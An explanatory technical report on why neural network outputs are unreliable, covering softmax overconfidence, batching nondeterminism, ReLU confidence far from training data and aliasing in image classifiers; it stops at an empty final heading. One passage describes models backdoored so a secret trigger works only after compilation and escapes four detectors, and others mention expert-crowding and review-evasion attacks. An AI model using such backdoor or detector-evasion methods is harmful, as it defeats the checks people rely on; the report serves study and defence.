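# Known weaknesses of neural network architectures that make their outputs unreliable

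## Architecture, training and the sources of unreliable output

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into another, such as a score for each possible label. Its designers choose the architecture, which is the fixed plan of the layers, their connections and the functions they compute. A training procedure then uses examples to adjust the weights, a large set of numbers inside the function, so the designers do not write the rule that links input to output themselves. Neural networks recognise images, reconstruct medical scans and write text, but they also produce unreliable outputs. Some of these failures come from the examples or the training procedure, and others come from the architecture.

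### What the designer fixes and what training sets

Most networks are chains of layers, in which each layer takes the output of the one before it: $F(x) = f_K(\dots f_2(f_1(x)))$. The most common layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds another list of weights, $Wx + b$. A chain of only these layers would be equivalent to a single one, so designers place an activation function between them, a fixed rule that acts on each number separately. ReLU, the most familiar, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

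The designer also picks the number format. Bfloat16, a common choice, stores each number in 16 bits, with a wide range but only two to three significant decimal digits. Training changes the weights but not these design choices. Each training step computes the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change with each weight. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Attackers compute the gradient for the input instead of the weights to find the small change to an image that raises the loss the most.

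Computers process inputs in groups, called batches, during both training and use, because graphics processors work most efficiently on many inputs at once. *Adaptive Request Scheduling for CodeLLM Serving with SLA Guarantees* (2025) describes how new requests can enter a batch while others are still being answered, so the batch keeps changing in a busy language-model service.

Numbers tend to grow or shrink out of range as they pass through many layers, so normalisation layers rescale them. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from the numbers for one input, or one part of it, and divides by their standard deviation, so that (1, 3) and (10, 30) both become (−1, 1). Learned weights then scale and shift the result. Batch normalisation instead computes the mean and standard deviation across the batch, which makes the result for each input depend on the other inputs in the batch.

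Many networks end with softmax, a function that turns raw scores, or logits, into positive weights that sum to one:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax turns a network's scores into weights by dividing each score's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 100 to every score leaves the weights unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Multiplying every score by five keeps the ranking but raises the top weight to 0.993. People often read the top weight as the network's confidence, but nothing in the formula ties it to whether the answer is correct, and the weights sum to one even when none of the labels fits.

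Softmax also sits inside the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, units of text or image, and holds a list of numbers for each. Tokens exchange information through attention layers. Three weight matrices turn each token's list into a query, a key and a value, and in the notation of Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, the layer computes

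$$\mathrm{Attn}(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and $d_k$ is the length of one query. Suppose a token has the query (2, 1, 0, 1) and can draw on three tokens with the keys (1, 1, 0, 1), (1, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). Multiplying query and key entry by entry and adding up gives 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives 2, 1 and 0, and softmax turns these into the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 from above. If the three values are the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, the token receives their weighted average, about 14.2. A small network of ordinary layers then processes each token separately, and the pair repeats many times. At the end the model computes one logit for every token in its vocabulary and picks the next token from those scores.

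A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. Formally, it is the smallest $L$ for which $\|F(x) - F(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$ holds for every pair of inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how to bound this constant using the constants of the network's layers. A linear layer's constant is the greatest stretch its matrix applies to any input, ReLU's is 1, and the constant of a chain is at most the product of its layers' constants. Twenty layers that can each double a change therefore have a joint bound of about a million, though the true constant is usually far lower. Standard attention has no finite constant. The weights it places on the values also depend on the input, so its possible magnification grows without limit as inputs get larger.

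### Four kinds of unreliable output

A network can assign a softmax probability near one to a wrong label, even when its output is stable under small changes to the input. Limiting the Lipschitz constant does not fix this. Brau and colleagues point out that a guarantee of stability does not ensure correctness, so a model that is confidently wrong at one input stays confidently wrong at all inputs close to it.

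A trivial change to the input can also change the output. An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to make the network err, and in a picture it is often too faint to see. These perturbations take little computation to find, but Brau and colleagues add that they rarely occur by chance unless they are large. A network can therefore pass every test with random noise and still fail when someone deliberately searches for a perturbation.

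A neural network's output can change even when its input does not. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation in language-model services to this effect. The order of additions depends on the batch size, which depends on the server's load, and the user controls neither.

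Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. They recorded its top-scoring token at 32,640 positions, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. The token changed at 62 positions (0.19%), all where the two leading logits were within 0.05 of each other. Repeating the run with each text alone changed none. But one changed token can alter everything after it. On school mathematics problems, 53.8% of generated answers differed somewhere between the two batch sizes before the researchers applied a remedy. The number format also had a large effect. In a separate comparison on a single type of processor, bfloat16 produced 320 changes, the more precise float16 produced 45, and 32-bit numbers produced none. *Instability Floors* (2026), which cites accuracy swings of up to nine percentage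 points from hardware and batching, treats the problem as a result of how models are served, not an unavoidable property of the hardware. Engineers can keep the order of addition constant, though this makes the model somewhat slower.

Finally, other users' inputs can degrade an output in a mixture-of-experts model. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If an expert can take only a limited number of tokens, one user's tokens can take the places that another's would have had. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) concludes that any routing scheme whose capacity limit is smaller than the number of tokens in the batch is open to deliberate crowding. Language models without expert layers keep the computations of different inputs apart, according to *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024). The rounding effect also involves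 the batch, but *LLM-42* (2026) explains that it changes only how a request's own sums are grouped and doesn't depend on the values of other users' tokens.

### When a weakness counts as architectural

Every failure of a trained network involves its architecture somehow, so this report calls a weakness architectural only if it meets one of two conditions. Either it follows from the design for a wide range of weights, or replacing the component removes it when the data and training stay the same. A chatbot that repeats an outdated fact from its training text meets neither condition, because a different activation function would leave the error in place and newer text would remove it.

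*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) provides evidence that adversarial vulnerability occurs across a wide range of weights. Its theorem covers networks with randomly drawn weights, including convolutional ones, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image. These networks are untrained, so a dataset can't be the cause of the vulnerability. With high probability over the draw, any given input has an adversarial perturbation nearby. For a plain network with 10,002 input numbers and a symmetric activation function, the formula implies that, in at least 97.8% of draws, some change of at most 12% of the input's length flips the sign of the output (barring an output of exactly zero).

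Trained weights, however, are not random draws. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) compared which inputs vision networks place close together. Two randomly initialized networks with the same architecture overlapped by 0.83 on average, but a trained network and a random one overlapped by only 0.19. A theorem that shows a weakness in networks with random weights is therefore a reason to test trained networks for it, but doesn't prove that they have it.

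Replacing a component gives more direct evidence of cause. Li and colleagues fed random text to untrained transformers with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. In a small model of the GPT-2 design, the most frequently predicted token came up 58.5 times as often as the top token in uniform random draws. The model's internal representations of unrelated texts pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.46, where 0 means unrelated and 1 identical. Attention layers alone gave almost exactly 0, and the networks that process each token separately gave 0.25 on their own. When the researchers replaced ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function symmetric about zero, in a stripped-down version of those networks and kept the random weights identical, the similarity vanished.

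ReLU makes unrelated inputs look similar because it never outputs a negative number, so its outputs share a positive average. For standard normal inputs, that average is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and the mean square is $1/2$, so the expected similarity of two unrelated inputs after one layer is $\frac{1/2\pi}{1/2} = 1/\pi$, or about 0.32. It rises towards 1 with more layers. Tanh outputs average zero, and the expected similarity stays at zero. The effect on predictions also depends on the rest of the design. In a small model of the LLaMA-2 type, the most frequently predicted token accounted for under 0.1% of predictions, barely above chance, compared with 2.6% to 6.75% in the comparable GPT-2 model.

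### Existence and frequency

Much of the theory in this field consists of proofs that a failure exists, but a failure can exist and still be rare. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that, for some standard of acceptable answers, every computable language model errs on infinitely many inputs. They also prove that good enough training data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of an error arbitrarily small. Both results can hold because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. For example, a chatbot that errs only on prompts longer than a billion characters, and on all of those, errs on infinitely many prompts that users would never enter. Because the first result applies to every architecture, it gives no reason to prefer one over another.

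An attacker chooses inputs deliberately rather than at random, so probability is the wrong measure when there is one. If the attacker has a practical way to find a failure that ordinary users would meet once in a century, they can trigger it on demand.

Proofs also rest on simplified models of a network. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) tested seven theories of what transformers can do against the behaviour of trained transformers, and none fitted throughout. Three of the theories assume that attention picks out single tokens instead of averaging over many, which would make it hard for a transformer to decide whether most bits in a string are ones. Yet small transformers trained on strings of 8 to 32 bits solved this task on strings of up to 256 bits. Five pretrained language models, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, all failed it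 at 128 bits. The small transformers did struggle to decide whether the number of ones was odd, as several theories predict. But they could not fit even their training examples, which suggests that training fails to find the right weights, not that such weights do not exist.

*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) proves that beyond a certain length, there are texts a transformer cannot reproduce exactly, and gives a formula for that length based on the model's precision and internal geometry. Real transformers copy almost perfectly up to a critical length, close to the calculated one, and then fail abruptly.

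### Where such a weakness enters

Developers choose a network's design first, so a weakness in the design is present before anyone has collected data. Few teams write their own layers, though. Most reuse existing code, along with any faults in it. *Why Attention Fails* (Jahan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a study of 555 faults in attention-based networks, opens with an example from BERT, an older language model from Google. When the code used one particular method of encoding positions and cached earlier results, it did not update the positions of new tokens. This made the attention weights wrong, and the program gave no warning. Someone could also exploit this reuse by publishing faulty code on purpose.

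Training can worsen a weakness in the design or partly compensate for it. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained models to widen the gap between their two highest logits, which reduced the changes due to batching by 35% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The rounding errors that cause these changes stayed as large as before, and outputs still changed when the two logits were close.

Before a trained model is deployed, a compiler translates it into fast code for a particular chip, merging and reordering operations. *ProCerDCL* (2026) notes that the compiled model can be mathematically equivalent to the original and still diverge from it when it runs. In an example from *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a compiler turns $((0.1x + 0.3) - 0.1)/\sqrt{1.0}$ into $0.1x + 0.2$, which is mathematically equivalent but rounds differently. These discrepancies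 are usually harmless. In tests with three compilers and 100 random inputs per model, they were minute and never changed a label.

Random inputs are a weak test here too. When Chen and colleagues searched for inputs on which a model's two highest scores are nearly equal, they found patterns that changed the prediction after compilation in 31 of 100 popular public models. They also built models designed to amplify the discrepancy. Four detectors for hidden behaviour did not flag these models before compilation, and a secret trigger pattern had no effect on them until they were compiled with an official, unmodified compiler, after which it worked every time.

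## ReLU classifiers that are confident far from their training data

A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs should give both labels similar probabilities when its input resembles neither. A standard ReLU classifier instead gives one label almost all of the softmax probability when the input is far enough from its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this happens in almost every direction, whatever the training data were.

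### Why the network is affine in pieces

For any input, each ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, outputting zero. Once we know which units are on, every layer is affine, so the whole chain of layers computes an affine function $Vx + a$. Inputs that switch on the same units share the same $V$ and $a$, and they fill a region with flat sides. There are finitely many regions because there are finitely many units.

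The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, for example, has three linear pieces. It equals 0 when $x$ is negative, $x$ when $x$ is between 0 and 1, and $2x - 1$ for all $x$ above 1. Convolutions, pooling and residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) all preserve this piecewise linear structure.

As $\alpha$ grows, the scaled input $\alpha x$ moves away from the origin along a straight line. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, so $\alpha x$ cannot return to a region it has left. There are finitely many regions, so $\alpha x$ eventually enters one that it never leaves, and from then on a single affine formula gives the network's output.

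### Why confidence tends to one

The theorem has one condition: within each region, no two rows of $V$ are identical. Then for almost every input $x$ (all but a set of zero volume) there is a class $k$ for which

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

where $f_r$ is the logit of class $r$. In the final region, that logit is $\alpha\langle v_r, x\rangle + a_r$, where $v_r$ is the class's row of $V$ and the angle brackets mean multiplying entry by entry and adding up. Let $k$ be the class with the largest $\langle v_r, x\rangle$. Because the rows differ, ties are possible only on a set of zero volume. The lead of class $k$ over class $r$ is

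$$\alpha\langle v_k - v_r, x\rangle + (a_k - a_r)$$

The first term grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the second stays fixed, so the lead grows without limit. The softmax weight of class $k$ is $1/(1 + \sum_{r \ne k} e^{-\text{lead}_r})$, and every exponential in that sum shrinks to zero.

Suppose a classifier has two logits, $2x$ and $-x$, for positive $x$. The first exceeds the second by $3x$, so the classifier's confidence in the first class is $1/(1+e^{-3x})$, which is about 95.3% at $x = 1$ and above 99.9999% at $x = 5$. If no training example had an $x$ above 1, nothing in the data justifies this increase. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all logits by a constant, only shifts the increase to larger values of $x$. With a constant of 10, the classifier is as confident at $x = 50$ as it was at $x = 5$ without scaling.

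The condition on the rows fails if every unit in a layer switches off along some direction. $V$ is then zero there, and the confidence stays constant. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that this happens in all the outer regions of a normally trained network, and they leave open how training could cause it.

Radial basis function networks avoid this problem. Each logit is a weighted sum of bumps $e^{-\gamma\|x - x_l\|^2}$ centred on the training examples $x_l$. Far from all the examples, the bumps shrink towards zero, so every logit approaches zero and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability close to $1/K$.

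### Confidence on noise and unrelated images

Hein and colleagues trained standard classifiers on four image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes). They measured the classifiers' average confidence, defined as the top softmax weight, on other images and on smoothed random noise. They also searched for worst-case noise by changing each value in a noise image by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to maximize confidence. The resulting images looked nothing like the training classes, yet all four classifiers gave them an average confidence that rounded to 1.000.

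Two training methods aim to lower this confidence. The simpler one fills half of each training batch with noise images and penalises confidence on them. The other, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), first takes 40 gradient steps to find a high-confidence image near each noise image, then penalises confidence on that image. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10.

| Input to the CIFAR-10 classifier | Standard training | Training on noise | ACET |
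|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Worst-case noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Error on CIFAR-10 test images | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% |

With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 0.1. ACET brings confidence on worst-case noise close to 0.1 without reducing accuracy, but it does not change confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which resemble the training images much more than noise does.

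The theorem also applies to networks trained with ACET, because they are still piecewise affine. The researchers multiplied uniform noise images by increasing factors until the classifier was 99.9% confident. For CIFAR-10, the median factor rose from 8.1 with standard training to 45.3 with ACET. For MNIST it rose from 1.5 to about $3 \times 10^{15}$, and for CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9.

### Inputs with a limited range

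Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum and so a valid image can't be scaled up indefinitely. They therefore scaled up noise images, moved them back into the valid range, and tested classifiers on the results. Standard classifiers were more than 95% confident on 98.7% to 99.9% of these images, depending on the dataset. For classifiers trained with ACET, the share was at most 3.4% on three datasets, but 50.2% on SVHN. High confidence within the valid range is thus an experimental result that the theorem suggests but doesn't prove.

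If a system sends only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer, an attacker can avoid review by submitting noise chosen to maximize the classifier's confidence. A developer can also put inputs outside the valid range by mistake. Image files usually store values from 0 to 255, but many networks expect values from 0 to 1. Forgetting the conversion makes every input 255 times too large, and standard classifiers became 99.9% confident on noise scaled by median factors of only 1.5 to 28.1.

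Other inputs, such as dates, have no natural maximum. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) extended the theorem to cases where only part of the input grows. The fixed part, such as a brain scan, adds a constant to the first layer, so the network behaves like a smaller ReLU network whose only input is the growing part.

One network was trained to predict the stage of a patient's disease using brain scans and dates from 2005–2008. On test data from the same period, its confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.10 on average. The gap was 0.52 on data from 2016–2022 and 0.55 on data from 2023–2025. These later test sets are small, with 92 and 11 observations, and the network's accuracy also fell sharply, which widens the gap even if confidence stays the same. But the results show that a few years between training and test data can be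 enough to make a network's confidence unreliable.

### An added class that wins far away

One architectural remedy adds a class for unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary extra class does not solve the problem, because its logit also grows linearly and any of the classes can win in a given direction. In Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, the extra class instead has the logit

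$$z_{k+1}(x) = w^\top G(x)^2 + b$$

where $G(x)$ is the list of numbers entering the last layer, the square applies to each number separately, and all entries of $w$ are positive. The ordinary logits are linear in $G(x)$, so the squared one overtakes them as $G(x)$ grows.

With a third logit of $0.1x^2$ added to the earlier example, whose logits were $2x$ and $-x$, the first class still has 99.9% of the weight at $x = 5$. It ties with the added class at $x = 20$, and at $x = 30$ the added class's logit is 30 higher. The theorem applies only in the limit of large $x$, and training alone determines how soon the added class takes over.

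Rashid and colleagues prove that, under a condition similar to the earlier one, a ReLU network with this extra class assigns almost every input to that class once the input is scaled up far enough. For other networks, they prove only that the confidence in an original class does not tend to one, though it may remain high.

The method, called PreLoad, was tested on noise scaled up by a factor of 10,000. With each detector's threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, standard networks accepted 99.4% to 100% of the scaled noise, and PreLoad accepted none. On a mix of noise and more realistic unfamiliar images, PreLoad reduced the share accepted by a CIFAR-10 classifier from 51.1% to 6.0%. An ordinary extra class reduced it to 5.7%, so this second improvement probably comes from the additional training images rather than the squared logit. Both methods trained on 300,000 additional images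 from outside the classifier's task, and having to collect such images is their main drawback.

### Confidence that depends on distance from the data

Another approach estimates how likely an input is to come from the familiar data. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, combine a classifier's softmax weight $s_y(x)$ with two density estimates, one for familiar inputs and one for all others:

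$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\, s_y(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)\,\frac{1}{M}}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of classes. If $p_{\text{out}}$ is 99 times $p_{\text{in}}$ and there are ten classes, a softmax weight of 1 gives a confidence of only 10.9%. Both densities are mixtures of Gaussians (bell curves in many dimensions), and the training procedure keeps every curve in $p_{\text{out}}$ wider than every curve in $p_{\text{in}}$. As a result, $p_{\text{in}}$ fades faster with distance from the training data, and the confidence provably falls to $1/M$. The proof includes a formula for how far away an input must be for its confidence to be this low.

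The method also gives an upper limit on confidence for a whole neighbourhood of an input. Meinke and Hein took 200 noise images and found the largest neighbourhood around each in which their model's confidence provably stays within 1.1 times the minimum. They then searched those neighbourhoods for images on which other models were more confident than on a typical real test image. The search succeeded every time against standard networks and against ensembles, which average the outputs of five networks. It succeeded in 0% to 3.5% of cases against ACET, depending on the dataset, and never against their own model. The method raised test error from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100, and by at most 0.2 points on the other four datasets. This method also needs example images from outside the task.

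*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) points out that a standard output layer bases its confidence on an input's distance from the boundary between classes, not its distance from the training data. The paper's method, SNGP, replaces that layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty rises as an input moves away from the training examples. Far from the data, its average logits approach zero and its uncertainty approaches a maximum, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities.

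This works only if the earlier layers keep unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones. SNGP therefore limits how much each layer can stretch its input, which constrains the network's Lipschitz constant. In a network of residual blocks $x + g(x)$, where each $g$ magnifies changes by at most a factor $c < 1$, $n$ blocks multiply distances by a factor between $(1-c)^n$ and $(1+c)^n$. With ten blocks and $c = 0.5$, this factor can be anywhere from about 0.001 to 58, so the guarantee is loose. A smaller $c$ tightens it but leaves the blocks less able to change their input, which can lower accuracy. Networks that compress their input cannot preserve all distances anyway. In practice, though, SNGP matches an ensemble at detecting unfamiliar inputs while using little more computation than one network, according to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026).

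A method that needs less computation leaves the network as it is and treats the weights of its last layer as uncertain, so predictions average over many plausible sets of weights. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) argue in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that this is sufficient, but they qualified the claim later that year in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. A common approximation, which SNGP also uses, divides the logits by $\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\text{variance}}$. In a ReLU network the variance grows with the square of the distance, so the divisor grows linearly, as the logits do, and the confidence levels off, though it can do so at too high a value. In the two-logit example, with a lead of $3x$ and a variance of $x^2$, it levels off at 99.2%. The later method adds a term that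 makes the variance grow with the cube of the distance, which brings the confidence down to an even split.

On the Alzheimer's data, an uncertain last layer reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.52 to 0.38 for 2016–2022, and from 0.55 to 0.34 for 2023–2025. Hoffmann and Klein used a small part of the later data to set the strength of the correction, so a hospital without such data might see less benefit. Accuracy barely changed, because the method only adjusts confidence.

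### Layer normalisation and current models

The theorem covers only ReLU networks, and *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that people often overstate its scope. But changing only the activation function may not help much. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) notes that GELU and Swish, two smooth alternatives, behave almost like ReLU on large inputs.

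Layer normalisation makes a bigger difference because its rescaling keeps the logits bounded if every path to the output passes through it. Rashid and colleagues conclude that such networks cannot become arbitrarily confident far from the training data. Batch normalisation doesn't prevent this, because it keeps the logits bounded on the training data but not far from it. Transformers normally contain layer normalisation or a close variant, so the theorem doesn't apply to them as it stands.

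Bounded logits can still produce high confidence. With two classes, a logit difference of 10 gives 99.995% confidence. Ziomek and colleagues prove that including a single layer normalisation bounds the average output of infinitely wide, fully trained networks, but they stress that a bounded prediction need not be correct. When they tested a small network on proteins larger than any in its training data, adding layer normalisation raised the share of variation it explained from 0.31 to 0.50. Their networks predicted quantities, not classes, so the result provides little evidence about confidence.

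*Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) reports that standard image classifiers still make many highly confident predictions on inputs that clearly belong to none of their classes. Training on artificial unfamiliar images reduced the number of such predictions, including for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The unfamiliar inputs in these ImageNet tests were ordinary photographs within the normal pixel range, so the limit theorem alone cannot explain the classifiers' confidence in these cases.

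## Image classifiers: downsampling, pooling and batch normalisation

An image classifier can also fail on photographs much like those in its training data. Moving the picture by one pixel, or adding grain like that of a cheap camera, sometimes changes the label. The causes include the layers that shrink the image, pooling (the rule they use to summarise each small window of values) and batch normalisation.

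### Aliasing

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. If the image shifts one pixel to the right, the layer's output, called a feature map, shifts with it. Many classifiers end with global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average, and the average doesn't depend on where the values are. Apart from effects at the border, a network built only from these steps would give an image and its shifted copy the same scores.

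Most networks also downsample, keeping only every second value of a feature map in each direction. This saves computation and lets later layers cover more of the picture, but it makes the result depend on position. For example, keeping every second value of the row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, starting with the first, gives 0, 0, 0. If the row moves by one step, the result is 1, 1, 1. Engineers call this aliasing, where a pattern too fine for the sampling grid turns into a coarser pattern that was never in the signal. Under the sampling theorem, the sampling rate must be at least twice the signal's highest frequency to avoid this.

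The standard remedy is to blur before downsampling. Suppose the blur replaces each value with the sum of a quarter of its left neighbour, half of itself and a quarter of its right neighbour. Every 0 becomes 1/4 + 0 + 1/4 = 0.5, and every 1 becomes 0 + 1/2 + 0 = 0.5. Downsampling then gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 for either position of the row. The blur erases the fine pattern, which the smaller grid couldn't have represented.

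Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window, has the same problem. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives the example of the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, which max pooling with windows of two reduces to 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row is shifted by one step, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. The effect compounds with repeated downsampling. InceptionResNetV2, a large convolutional classifier, shrinks its input by a total factor of 60 in each direction, so only one shift in 3,600 lines up exactly with its sampling grid.

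### How often a one-pixel change alters the label

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested six pretrained networks on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet. In one test they cropped a square from each photograph and moved the crop by one pixel. In another they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. They also tried using a smoothly coloured background, and enlarging the photograph by one pixel instead of moving it. People can't see any of these changes, but the networks' top label changed in up to about 30% of cases.

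The rate depended heavily on the test. For five of the six networks, it was 5% to 14% with the moving square and 11% to 29% with the black background. Azulay and Weiss applied the same kind of change to every image and did not search for a harmful one. Someone who can try many shifts and choose the most harmful will succeed more often.

Training on randomly positioned crops taught these networks to ignore small shifts only in pictures that resemble the training images. ImageNet's photographs follow strong conventions. Nearly all its Tibetan terriers, for example, appear in centred close-ups. After a small shift, the label almost never changed for the test photographs most similar to the training set, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least similar, even with the same cropping as in training.

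Attacking a classifier by shifting the image requires no access to the network's weights or gradients. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, give the example of a person who keeps moving in front of a face scanner until it reports a match. The same failure can also happen by accident, because a product that crops or resizes images slightly differently from the test code may assign different labels to the same photographs.

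### What each repair guarantees

Zhang's method splits max pooling into two steps and adds a blur between them. The network first takes the maximum at every position, so shifting the input only shifts the maxima. It then blurs the maxima and keeps every second value. In the example above, the maxima are 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Blurring and downsampling them gives either 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 or 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. The two results still differ, but both average 0.75, whereas the unblurred versions averaged 0.5 and 1.

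On ImageNet, the widest blur raised the consistency of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, by 2.1 percentage points. Consistency is how often two shifted copies of an image receive the same label. Doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6 points. Blurring also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, depending on the blur, and reduced the error rate on corrupted images from 60.6% to 58.1%.

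Blurring does not guarantee invariance. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time for photographs on a black background, and up to 20% of the time for atypical photographs. They trace this to the activation function. In an example adapted from theirs, a single bright point, blurred and downsampled, becomes 0, 4, 4, 0 in one position and 1, 6, 1, 0 in the next. Both rows sum to 8. If the next layer subtracts 5 and applies ReLU, the first row becomes all zeros and the second becomes 0, 1, 0, 0. The rows now have different sums, so the averages that the classifier uses also differ.

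Another approach changes which pixels are kept instead of changing the signal. Downsampling by two in each direction can keep any of four sets of pixels, and a standard network always keeps the same one. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, compute the sum of squares for each set and keep the set with the largest. Shifting the picture only reorders the sets, so the network keeps the same values. With the row 0, 1, 0, 1, it keeps the ones, and it still does if the row shifts to 1, 0, 1, 0. ReLU can't undo this, because it acts on the same values in both cases.

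The guarantee covers whole-pixel circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. It holds even before training, unless two sets tie exactly. The advantage shrinks for real shifts, which bring new content in at the border. The table gives the consistency of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained without shifted images.

| Downsampling in ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, circular shifts | ImageNet, circular shifts | CIFAR-10, shifted crops |
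|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.9% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Widest blur | 98.2% | 87.9% | 95.1% |
| Adaptive grid | 100% | 100% | 95.1% |
| Adaptive grid and widest blur | 100% | 99.98% | 96.3% |

With shifted crops and ordinary zero padding, the adaptive grid alone does no better than the widest blur. It does better on unfamiliar images. On upside-down CIFAR-10 images with circular shifts, its consistency stayed at 100%, while the blurred network's fell to 89.2%. But the adaptive grid's accuracy on those images was only 44.8%, so it often gave the same wrong answer at every position.

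Cameras rarely move by a whole number of pixels, and the adaptive grid guarantees nothing for fractions of a pixel. Michaeli and colleagues extend the guarantee to these shifts by replacing the activation function. ReLU puts a sharp corner into a smooth signal, which creates arbitrarily high frequencies, so no finite grid avoids aliasing. A polynomial raises the highest frequency only by a factor equal to its degree. Squaring a wave, for example, at most doubles its frequency:

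$$\cos^2(\omega t) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(2\omega t)$$

Their network first interpolates the feature map onto a finer grid, then applies a degree-two polynomial, filters out the high frequencies this creates and returns to the original grid. They prove that the output does not change under shifts by whole or fractional pixels if the shifts are circular and the interpolation is ideal. The guarantee also required a different form of layer normalisation, which slightly lowered accuracy.

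Removing downsampling altogether is simpler. Azulay and Weiss trained a small network without downsampling on CIFAR-10. It was perfectly invariant in their shift tests and about as accurate (80%) as the version with downsampling. This approach needs too much computation to be practical for large images.

Some older designs, such as VGG-16, also depend on position because they end with layers that assign a separate weight to each location in their feature maps. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, inserted global average pooling into VGG-16 at several depths and tested it on 160 ImageNet classes with shifts of up to 50 pixels. The average loss of accuracy relative to the centred image fell from 0.09 to 0.05, while mean accuracy stayed at about 0.64. The modification does not guarantee invariance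 to single-pixel shifts, because the network still downsamples. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, accuracy peaked whenever the shift was a multiple of the pooling window's width.

### Ranking 1,174 models under noise

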